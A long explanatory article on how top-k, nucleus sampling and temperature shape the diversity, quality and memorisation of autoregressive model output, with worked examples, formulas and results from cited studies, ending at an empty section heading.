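# How top-k and nucleus sampling thresholds affect diversity, fidelity and memorisation in autoregressive models

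## How a model writes one token at a time, and three things asked of its output

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, choosing each based on the elements before it. The large language models behind chatbots work this way, as do many models that generate medical records, proteins and images. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next elements, and a separate piece of code called the decoding rule uses them to choose one. Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling are the two best-known decoding rules that discard the less likely options before choosing. Each has a threshold that users can change without retraining the model. The threshold affects how varied the output is, how closely it resembles real data, and how readily it repeats the model's training data.

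### From scores to a token

A model reads and writes in units called tokens. In text, a token is usually a word or a fragment of a word, and a language model's vocabulary (the list of all the tokens it can use) typically holds tens of thousands of them. The same mathematics applies when a token is a diagnosis code in a patient's history, an amino acid in a protein, or a code for one patch of an image.

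Given the sequence so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, written q. Suppose the text so far is "The story begins with", and leave all but four tokens out of the arithmetic. A model might give "a" a probability of 50%, "the" 25%, and "an" and "her" 12.5% each. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example.)

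Full sampling draws the next token from q unchanged. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, where each token occupies a segment as long as its probability. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Full sampling therefore produces every passage as often as the model's probabilities imply, though those probabilities may not match the real world.

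Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "a", so the same prompt gives the same text every time. It can still miss the most probable passage. Suppose "a" has a probability of 50% and "the" has 25%. If no token has a probability above 5% after "a", but "death" has 20% after "the", then no two-token continuation starting with "a" can exceed 2.5%, while "the death" has 5%. Greedy decoding misses "the death" because it has already chosen "a". Random sampling rarely follows the greedy path for long. If the most probable token has a probability of 50% at every step, ten draws in a row will all pick it about once in a thousand attempts.

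Temperature, written T, adjusts the distribution before the draw. It divides every raw score by the same positive number:

$$q_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the raw score of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result, which makes the example easy to work out.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
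|---|---|---|---|
| a | 72.7% | 50% | 36.9% |
| the | 18.2% | 25% | 26.1% |
| an | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| her | 4.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |

As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. At any temperature above zero, the tokens keep their ranking and each has a nonzero probability, so lowering the temperature can make unlikely tokens rarer but cannot exclude them.

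### Output quality and distributional fidelity

People who evaluate generative models often use "fidelity" to mean two different things. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) separates measures that compare individual samples with real data points from measures that compare whole populations. The two need separate names because a decoding rule can improve one and worsen the other.

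Output quality, also called precision or validity, is how often a single output is acceptable. For example, the sentence makes sense, the program runs, or the medical record could belong to a patient. Distributional fidelity is how closely the outputs, as a set, match the statistics of real data. For synthetic patient records, this includes whether the right share of patients has diabetes, and whether diabetes and kidney disease occur together as often as they do in a real hospital. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), which concerns synthetic tables of data, makes the same distinction, using one kind of measure for the distributions of single variables and the correlations between pairs of them, and another for whether each synthetic row falls in a region where real rows lie.

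A set of outputs can do very well on the first count and poorly on the second. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with pictures of cats. Most of the real pictures show orange tabbies or calicos, and a few show caracals. Suppose a generator produces mostly caracals, along with some of the others. Every picture it makes could be real, and it leaves out no kind of cat. It therefore scores perfectly on the standard versions of precision and recall (the usual technical name for coverage), even though its proportions of cats are badly wrong. The paper proposes also measuring how typical the outputs are. For a perfect generator, 90% of the outputs fall in the smallest region that holds 90% of the real data, 50% fall in the smallest region that holds 50%, and so on for every fraction.

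Suppose 2 in 1,000 real patients have a rare disease, and a model has learned this rate exactly. A rule that keeps only the most likely codes at each step will drop the code for that disease, so nobody in the synthetic population will have it. The rule will also drop many codes that make no sense in context, which makes the average record more believable.

The same split appears in text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They used the language model GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding rules, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Human text scored 12.38, greedy text 1.50 and fully sampled text 22.73. Greedy decoding also got stuck in a loop in 73.66% of its outputs, against 0.28% for human text. Full sampling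 reproduced the human pattern of common and rare words almost perfectly, but its passages were often incoherent. One continuation of a news item about stranded whales included a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". Distributional fidelity therefore covers several statistics, and a decoding rule may match human text on one but not another.

In the same study, Holtzman and colleagues combined human judgement and statistical match in one score by testing how easily a classifier could tell model text from human text, given human ratings and the model's own probabilities. Text from top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to zero, although the human judges favoured it. The scores were low because the cut-off assigns a probability of exactly zero to most of the vocabulary. To get usable scores, the researchers had to blend a tenth of the original distribution back in.

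### Diversity

Diversity is how much of the range of possible good outputs the samples cover. The definition is limited to good outputs because text that is close to random can score highly on measures based on entropy or the number of distinct words, as Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) measured the entropy of short word sequences across 50,000 samples and paired it with human ratings of quality so that gibberish could not score well on variety alone. Recall includes the quality condition because it measures how much of the real distribution the model's samples cover.

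The simplest definition of recall counts a real sequence as covered if the model could produce it at all. That is too generous for a model whose every token has some positive probability: under full sampling it could produce anything. The version that Verine and colleagues use therefore compares amounts. Write P(x) for the true probability of a sequence x and Q(x) for the model's. Then

$$\beta_\lambda = \sum_x \min\left(P(x),\, \frac{Q(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

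With λ = 0.1, a sequence counts in full if the model produces it at least a tenth as often as it really occurs, and proportionally less if the model produces it less often. Precision has a mirror-image formula, which penalises the model for producing sequences far more often than they really occur.

The distinction matters for temperature. Raising T always makes the output more random, and people often raise it to get more variety. Verine and colleagues analysed a simplified model of language in which only a small set of tokens is acceptable at each step. As T rose, recall typically climbed to a peak and then fell, ending lower than at T = 1. Beyond the peak, most of the added randomness goes to unacceptable tokens, which vastly outnumber the acceptable ones.

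How much diversity is useful depends on the task. A program has to run, so variety among programs that crash is useless. A prompt like "The news says that ...", an example from Nadeem and colleagues, has many reasonable continuations, so a rule that always returns the same one fails even if that one is good.

### Memorisation

Alaa and colleagues note that a generator could achieve perfect fidelity and diversity by returning random training records, so they add a third measure, the share of outputs that are new. The concern here is memorisation, a model's retention of particular training sequences.

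*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which is a property of its outputs. A model can store a sequence in its weights in some form and never output it. A decoding rule such as a top-k or nucleus threshold leaves the weights unchanged, so it can change how often memorised text appears but not what the model has memorised.

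The usual test for exact reproduction splits a training text into a beginning and a continuation, gives the model the beginning, and checks whether it returns the continuation word for word. Most researchers run this test with greedy decoding, which gives a yes-or-no result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that greedy decoding can miss memorised text that random sampling would find. They instead measure the extraction probability, the chance that one attempt under a stated sampling rule yields the exact continuation.

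A short match is weak evidence of memorisation, since a capable model may complete a short phrase correctly just because the phrase is predictable. Cooper gives the standard minimum in the field as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. With 10-token continuations, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation would have occurred without training on those passages. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 50-token minimum is a convention for prose, though. A complete patient record may be shorter, and then only a comparison with unseen records can distinguish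 memorisation from predictability.

Near-exact reproduction allows small differences. Researchers normally count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the training text (the edit distance) and set a limit. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model, allows an edit distance of 10%. Exact matching alone would treat a copied paragraph with one misplaced comma as original, which is wrong for privacy or copyright purposes. However, researchers have to choose the limit, and reproduction rates measured under different limits are not comparable.

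Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set, without needing the model to reproduce it. The simplest attacks in the survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, measure the model's prediction error on the record, assuming that the error is lower for records the model has seen. Some records are easy for any model to predict, so a refinement subtracts a second, reference model's error on the same record. An attacker who can read the model's full probabilities doesn't need samples, so a sampling cut-off gives no protection. The sampling rule does matter when the attacker has only a published set of synthetic records, because it shaped those records.

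### Why people began to discard unlikely tokens

Full sampling often works for short outputs but causes trouble in longer ones. Softmax gives every token some probability, and with tens of thousands of tokens the implausible ones add up even though each is very unlikely. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a tail of implausible tokens that holds 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing from it is 0.97 to the power 500, less than one in a million. Even if the tail held only 0.1%, about two passages in five would contain such a token. One is enough to do harm, because the model then has to continue from it. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) drew only from the 10 most likely words because fully random sampling brings in very unlikely words, and the model has not seen such mistakes in training. Holtzman and colleagues later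 called this problem the "unreliable tail". In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each token drawn is one that could really occur there. The threshold may also discard many tokens that could really occur.

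## What top-k and nucleus sampling do to the distribution

At each step, top-k and nucleus sampling both rank the tokens by probability, discard the lower end of the ranking and sample from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps as few of the top-ranked tokens as it needs to reach a fixed share of the total probability.

### The two algorithms

Top-k sampling became widely known in 2018 through Fan and colleagues, who built a system that wrote short stories from a written premise. At each step, the system sampled from the 10 most probable words in a vocabulary of about 105,000. They rejected beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, because it gave short, generic stories full of common phrases from the training data. They also tuned a temperature for each model, so people were combining top-k and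 temperature from the start.

One step of top-k sampling runs as follows:

1. The network computes the next-token distribution q.
2. The program sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the first k. If several tokens tie for the last place, it picks among them arbitrarily.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the kept tokens. The total is the retained mass, Z.
4. It sets every other token's probability to zero and divides each kept token's probability by Z, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.
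5. It draws the next token from the result.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed the following year, changes only step 2. The program goes down the ranking, adding up probabilities until the running total reaches the threshold p. It keeps every token it has passed, including the one that took the total to p or beyond. If S is the set of kept tokens, both rules produce the same kind of distribution:

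$$r(v) = \begin{cases} q(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)$$

Two made-up distributions show how much top-k and nucleus sampling can differ. In the first, five tokens have probabilities 0.85, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. In the second, ten tokens have probability 0.1 each.

| Distribution | Rule | Tokens kept | Retained mass | Probabilities after rescaling |
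|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.876, 0.082, 0.041 |
| Peaked | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.914, 0.086 |
| Flat | Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.333 each |
| Flat | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.111 each |

On the flat distribution, top-k sampling discards seven tokens that are as probable as the three it keeps. Real contexts like this are common. For example, hundreds of nouns could follow "She opened the box and found a". Holtzman and colleagues argued that a small k makes text bland in these contexts, while a large k lets in unsuitable tokens where the distribution is peaked. Rescaling then makes those tokens more likely than they were before the cut. In their experience, the nucleus ranged from one token to about a thousand, depending on the context. Later rules, covered below, set the cut-off from other features of the distribution.

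Rescaling leaves the odds between any two kept tokens unchanged. In the peaked example, the top token is 10.6 times as likely as the second both before and after the cut. Temperature changes the odds between tokens but excludes none. Nadeem and colleagues proved that top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and temperatures below 1 all lower the distribution's entropy (its overall randomness), keep the tokens in the same order of probability, and preserve the relative spacing of the kept tokens' log-probabilities.

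To find out which of these properties matter, they built rules that violated them and tested the rules on a small GPT-2 model trained on news text. One rule adjusted every distribution to the same entropy, sometimes raising it, and did much worse than the standard rules at the same level of diversity. Another mixed random noise into the probabilities of the kept tokens, and did worse as the noise grew. A third deleted tokens at random anywhere in the ranking except the very top, and did about as well as top-k and nucleus sampling. These results suggest that a sampling rule has to reduce randomness without distorting the relative probabilities of the tokens it keeps, but does not have to remove only the lowest-ranked tokens.

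### Temperature before or after the cut

Most systems offer a temperature and a cut-off together, and the program has to apply one before the other. For top-k sampling the order makes no difference, because temperature never changes the ranking. For nucleus sampling it does, as La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, explains: the rule decides from the probabilities themselves, and temperature has changed those. The peaked distribution above, with p = 0.9, gives these results:

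| Order | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then nucleus | 1 token; the top one has 100% | 2 tokens; 91.4% | 4 tokens; 59.6% |
| Nucleus, then temperature | 2 tokens; 99.1% | 2 tokens; 91.4% | 2 tokens; 76.5% |

When temperature comes before truncation, a nucleus threshold of 0.9 amounts to greedy decoding at T = 0.5 and keeps nearly every token at T = 2. When truncation comes first, temperature only redistributes probability among the tokens that remain.

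Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that, by default, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies it last. They also logged how many tokens each rule admitted while ten models wrote long texts. With temperature first and p = 0.9, the median nucleus held 2 tokens at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. The jump is so large because the vocabulary is large. If 100,000 tokens are each a million times less likely than the top token at T = 1, their combined probability is a tenth of the top token's. At T = 2, each is only a thousand times less likely, and their combined probability is a hundred times the top token's.

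At ordinary settings the order matters much less. La Rosa ran nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 in both orders on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, and swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at T = 0.7 and T = 1.

Cut-off rules also interact. Many programs apply top-k first, rescale the remaining probabilities, and then apply nucleus sampling, so fewer tokens may be needed to reach p. In the peaked example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 each keep two tokens when used alone. Applied in that order, they keep only one, because rescaling after top-k raises the top token's probability from 0.85 to 0.914, which exceeds p. A published p therefore gives little information about the actual cut unless the paper also reports the temperature, any other rules and their order.

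### The cost of one cut

How far a cut-off moves the distribution depends on the retained mass and on nothing else. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest disagreement the two can have about the probability of any event. For the model's distribution q and the truncated distribution r, the kept tokens have gained 1 − Z in total and the discarded tokens have lost 1 − Z:

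$$\mathrm{TV}(r, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_{v \in S}\Big(\frac{q(v)}{Z} - q(v)\Big) + \sum_{v \notin S} q(v)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - Z) + (1 - Z)\big] = 1 - Z$$

(Some papers leave out the half and so get 2(1 − Z).)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, with the average taken over draws from one of them. Draws from the truncated distribution only ever give kept tokens, and for each of those the ratio r/q is 1/Z. So

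$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v \in S} r(v) \log \frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z$$

The divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖r), averages over draws from q, which sometimes include discarded tokens. Because r gives those tokens zero probability, the divergence is infinite however little probability the cut removed. For the same reason, a truncated model has infinite perplexity on any human text that contains even one discarded token.

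| Retained mass | Total variation distance | KL(r‖q), in natural-log units | KL(q‖r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.030 | infinite |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.073 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.204 | infinite |

The removed probability can be redistributed in ways other than dividing by Z. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) treats top-k sampling as two operations, selecting tokens and redistributing the probability removed by the selection, and generalises the second. The total variation distance is 1 − Z for every scheme that doesn't lower the probability of a kept token, but the KL divergence can differ between these schemes. Dividing by Z gives the lowest KL(r‖q) of any distribution confined to the kept tokens, so by this measure it is the smallest change to the model's distribution that removes the tail.

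Nucleus sampling keeps Z at or above p, so the distance is at most 1 − p at every step. Top-k sampling guarantees only that Z is at least k divided by the vocabulary size, the value for a completely flat distribution. With k = 50 and 50,000 tokens, that minimum is 0.001. Real distributions are rarely so flat, but Holtzman and colleagues noted that the mass top-k retains varies widely from one step to the next.

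These figures all measure distance from the model's distribution, which itself contains errors. Full sampling scores zero on each of them, yet it produced the passage about the "umidauda". A cut that retains 0.9 of the probability moves the output towards real text if the discarded tokens are all mistakes, and away from it by the same amount if they are all legitimate.

### From one step to a whole text

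The effect of truncation compounds quickly over a sequence. If every nucleus kept exactly 0.9 of the probability, a token sampled from the full distribution would fall inside the nucleus nine times in ten, and all the tokens in a 100-token text would do so with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Nucleus sampling could therefore produce almost none of the 100-token texts sampled from the full distribution.

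With p = 0.9, the nucleus holds at least 0.9 of the probability mass at each step. It usually holds more, because the token that crosses the threshold tends to take the total past it, and when the model is nearly sure of the next token the nucleus may hold 0.99 or more. If the nucleus held 0.97 of the mass at every step, about 5% of 100-token texts sampled from the full distribution would stay inside it throughout. At 0.99, about 37% would.

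Write Q(x) for the probability of a whole sequence under full sampling and R(x) for its probability under the cut-off rule. Each token of an allowed sequence has had its probability divided by the retained mass at that step, so

$$R(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

for a sequence of n tokens that all survive, and R(x) = 0 for any other. Every allowed sequence becomes more likely, or at least no less likely. The total variation distance between the two distributions over sequences is therefore just the probability that R takes away, which is the chance that a fully sampled text contains at least one discarded token. This is the same chance that makes full sampling risky in long texts. A cut-off removes every such text, whether or not the stray token did any damage.

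Truncation redistributes the removed probability among the texts that can still be generated. If the retained mass is exactly 0.9 at each of 100 steps, each of these texts becomes about 37,600 times as likely as under full sampling. This matters for memorised passages, as a later section explains.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, represent this as a tree. Each node is a partial text, each branch is a possible next token, and a complete text is a path from the root to a leaf. A cut-off removes branches along with everything that follows them. In the earlier example of the rare disease, thousands of patient histories may continue from the diagnosis, with its treatments, complications and later visits. If the diagnosis falls outside the cut-off, none of these histories can appear, even if many of their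 later codes are nearly certain once the diagnosis is present.

A token that is cut in one context may be kept in another, though. The same code may rank high enough to be kept after a record of the right symptoms. A cut-off removes a token from the output altogether only if the token ranks too low in every context that the sampler can reach. But it removes surprising uses of tokens in every context, and a long text usually contains a few of them.

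### Rescaling at each step, or once for the whole sequence

Top-k and nucleus sampling discard some tokens at every step and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives a different distribution over complete texts than removing every text that contains a discarded token from the model's distribution and rescaling once.

Suppose we generate two tokens using top-k sampling with k = 2. At the first step, A has a probability of 50% and B has 40%. After A, the top tokens are C with 50% and D with 40%. After B, the distribution is much flatter: E has 30%, F has 10%, and the other 60% is spread thinly over many tokens.

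| Sequence | Model's probability | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 25% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| A D | 20% | 24.7% | 32.8% |
| B E | 12% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| B F | 4% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

The model gives "A C" more than twice the probability of "B E", and rescaling once keeps that ratio. Rescaling step by step makes "B E" the most likely sequence, because the cut after B removes 60% of the probability and rescaling gives all of it to the two remaining tokens, whereas the cut after A removes only 10%. In general, a sequence gains most from step-by-step rescaling if the cuts along it remove a lot of probability.

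*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some models, the KL divergence between the two versions grows in proportion to the length of the text. It also proves that the divergence is at most the maximum length times log(1/m), where m is the least probability mass the rule can retain at a step. For 100 tokens, this limit is about 10.5 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and about 690 for top-k with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000. The typical divergence may be far lower than these limits, but they show that a threshold on probability bounds the distortion much more tightly than a threshold on the number of tokens.

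Gareev and colleagues tested whether this distortion is harmful and whether rescaling once would give better text. They used four Pythia models, open language models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Rescaling once exactly is infeasible because it requires adding up the probabilities of all allowed texts, so they approximated it. They drew 500 texts with the ordinary step-by-step rule, accepted or rejected each in turn according to its probability under the target distribution, and kept the last one accepted. They repeated this 200 times for each setting and compared the results with human web text using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model texts as a set more closely resemble the human ones.

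Rescaling only once did much worse than the usual rescaling. On the largest model, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 scored 0.51 with the usual rescaling and 0.11 with a single rescaling, and top-k sampling with k = 100 scored 0.38 and 0.06 respectively. Full sampling scored between 0.53 and 0.59 in two runs. The texts from a single rescaling were shorter and more repetitive, with stray symbols and disjointed phrases.

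When texts can run to hundreds of tokens, the fully sampled ones that never leave the nucleus are mostly those that had few chances to leave it. Some are short, and others have fallen into a loop, where the model is almost certain of each next token and hardly any probability lies outside the nucleus. Rescaling once preserves these texts' advantage. Rescaling at every step offsets it, because more varied text gains probability at each step, while a loop with a retained mass near 1 gains almost nothing from the division. Top-k and nucleus sampling therefore owe part of their success to a side effect of rescaling, and not just to the removal of bad tokens. The experiment used models that were small by current standards and had no human judges, so the size of the effect in a modern model remains unknown.

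### Texts that cannot end

A model stops writing by producing an end token, which has a probability at each step like any other token. If that probability is 0.1% at every step, text from full sampling ends after 1,000 tokens on average, and the chance that it runs past 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. If the end token instead falls below the top-k or nucleus cut-off at every step, the model can never produce it, and the text continues until something outside the model stops it.

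Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that truncated decoding can run forever even when the model is certain to stop under full sampling. They constructed a small network that always gives the end token a negative raw score and every other token a positive one. The end token therefore always ranks last, but its probability never drops below a fixed positive level, so full sampling is certain to stop eventually. Any rule that leaves out the lowest-ranked token is certain never to stop. Their theorem covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling.

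The network in the proof is artificial, but in experiments with models trained on Wikipedia text, the same researchers found outputs that ran far past the longest training sequence. Their simplest remedy is to keep the end token in the candidate set at every step, whatever its rank. After rescaling, its probability is then at least what the model assigned, which they proved is enough to guarantee an ending. They also proposed a model whose probability of ending rises steadily towards 1 as the text grows. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, objected that in real language this probability should not always rise. A training set may contain both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl", so once the text continues past "boy", the probability of ending immediately should fall. Their version lets the probability fall and rise again, provided that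 it approaches 1 in the long run. In practice, most systems rely on a maximum length, which hides the problem by cutting the text off.

Repetition can trap a model in a similar way. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, the phrase became more probable each time the model repeated it. Chen and Wang (2026) showed in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* how a cut-off can make such a loop permanent. Full sampling always leaves some chance of a different token. Nucleus sampling with p above one half reduces that chance to zero once the looping token's probability reaches p, because that token then fills the nucleus alone. If this happens at every position in the phrase and persists, the loop never ends.

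Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 200 repetitions. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were inescapable during the last ten repetitions, while under full sampling none were. They acknowledge that full sampling may still take a very long time to escape. Within a fixed length limit, a tiny chance of escape is little better than none. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied before the nucleus cut, a loop can lock once the repeated token's original probability reaches 0.823 instead of 0.9. Top-k sampling alone, with k of 2 or more, always leaves at least one other token available.

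Nucleus sampling was developed partly to reduce repetition, and it repeats less than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding continues a loop whenever the looping token is the most probable one, whereas nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 can choose a different token until the looping token's probability reaches 90%.

### Precision at the expense of recall

People usually prefer text generated with a cut-off, although by the measures above a cut-off can only make a model worse, since it moves the output away from the learned distribution and makes perplexity infinite. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) explains this preference by comparing what training optimises with what users want. The paper defines a "sampling adapter" as any function that turns one next-token distribution into another before the draw, such as top-k sampling, nucleus sampling or temperature.

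Training penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that really came next. The penalty becomes infinite if that probability is zero, so the model learns to leave some probability on every token in every context, which favours recall. But a user notices an absurd sentence and is unlikely to notice that the model could never have written some other good one. Meister and colleagues therefore suggest that an adapter shifts the model from an objective that favours recall to one that gives more weight to precision. The proof by Finlayson and colleagues supports the part about precision.

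To test the idea, they used two versions of cross-entropy, an average of negative log-probabilities. The forward version averages over real tokens and penalises a model that gives them little probability, so it tracks recall. The reverse version averages over the model's own tokens and penalises those that are unlikely under the reference distribution, so it tracks precision. The reference was either real web text or GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smaller models tested. They ran five adapters on two sizes of GPT-2 and on a small GPT-Neo model, adding a millionth to each probability where necessary to avoid infinities. They also generated 1,000 continuations for each setting and scored them with MAUVE.

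Stronger cut-offs generally worsened forward cross-entropy and improved reverse cross-entropy, as the account predicts. Intermediate settings had the highest MAUVE scores, although neither recall nor precision was at its best there. The experiment therefore supports a trade-off between recall and precision, but not the simpler claim that more precision means better text.

With GPT-J as the reference, reverse cross-entropy had almost no rank correlation with MAUVE (between −0.11 and 0.08, depending on the model). Reverse KL divergence had a strong one, between −0.73 and −0.80, where the negative sign means that lower divergence went with better MAUVE scores. The two measures differ only in that reverse KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the model's own distribution. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the model always produces the token the reference rates most likely, so it favours the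 most predictable output. The entropy term in reverse KL divergence offsets this by lowering the divergence of more random output when cross-entropy is equal, which accounts for its stronger correlation with MAUVE.

Meister and colleagues found that as the cut-offs became stronger, the total variation distance to GPT-J rose but the distance to real text generally fell. They had no clear explanation for the fall, but it is likely due to how they measured the distance. Each position in a real text has only one next token, so the reference distribution puts 100% on that token. The distance then depends only on how much probability the model gives that token, and putting all the probability on the most likely candidate minimises it on average. Greedy decoding would therefore score better than a perfect copy of the true distribution, so a falling distance to real text is not evidence that a cut-off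 improves distributional fidelity. The comparison with GPT-J avoids this problem but inherits GPT-J's errors.

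## How the threshold changes the diversity and quality of text

Lowering k or p makes a model's text more predictable and less varied and, up to a point, improves the average passage. Researchers first measured these effects on models that continued a given text. Chatbots are a harder case because the training that turns such a model into an assistant seems to leave fewer likely answers to sample from.

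### The first measurements

The perplexity and loop rates given earlier for greedy decoding and full sampling come from a comparison by Holtzman and colleagues that also covered top-k and nucleus sampling. They also measured Self-BLEU, which is based on a machine translation score called BLEU. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a text also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means that the outputs share many phrases. They compared each of 1,000 passages with the 4,999 others in its set.

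HUSE, in the last column below, is the classifier-based score described earlier. Higher is better.

| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages stuck in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9, no cut-off | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
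| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

Greedy decoding and full sampling deviate from human text in opposite directions on both perplexity and Self-BLEU. The setting in the third row was common at the time, and with it the model looped about 30 times as often as human text does.

Much of nucleus sampling's lead over top-k sampling in Holtzman and colleagues' experiments came from the choice of k. Values of p between 0.9 and 1 gave roughly human levels of Self-BLEU, while values of k up to 100 gave outputs that were too alike. With k = 640, however, top-k sampling had the same Self-BLEU as nucleus sampling and nearly the same HUSE score. Holtzman and colleagues still concluded that nucleus sampling was the best available rule for long text. They objected that passages generated with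 such a large k varied a lot in likelihood, which hinted at occasional incoherence, and that people rarely used values above 100. The second objection is fair as practical advice, but it shows only that nucleus sampling was better at the usual settings, not that it is the better rule.

### Comparing whole curves

If one sampling rule gives better sentences and another gives more varied ones, measuring each at a single setting can't show which rule is better. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way round this. The paper examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a classifier that tries to recognise generated text. Several papers had reported that text GANs wrote better sentences than ordinary language models.

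One standard test used artificial data. A small fixed network generates the "real" text, so researchers can measure the quality of a generated sentence exactly, as the probability that this network assigns to it. The resulting score is better when it is lower. The best published GAN scored 6.91, and an ordinary language model at temperature T = 1 scored 9.40. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the language model's temperature, it scored 5.50 at T = 0.4 and 4.58 at T = 0.001, better than every GAN in the comparison. The test didn't measure diversity, so the model scored best at a setting where it generates the same sequence over and over.

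Their remedy was to generate text at many temperatures and plot quality against diversity for each model. One model is better than another if it gives higher quality at every level of diversity. By this standard, the ordinary language models beat the GANs on both the artificial data and news text. The same method works for decoding rules: one can vary k, p and T over their ranges and check whether the curves differ.

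Caccia and colleagues also printed samples from their news model. At T = 2 the grammar broke down. At T = 1 the sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense as a whole, and at T = 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time. They judged the sentences at T = 0.7 to be both good and varied enough.

They also found a problem with measuring quality by BLEU, which compares generated text with real text. When they lowered the temperature slightly, to about 0.95, the model's BLEU score equalled that of its training data, but the sentences were still poor. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until the score for five-word sequences was twice that of the training data. A quality score based on shared phrases therefore needs checking against human judgements.

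### Top-k and nucleus sampling at equal diversity

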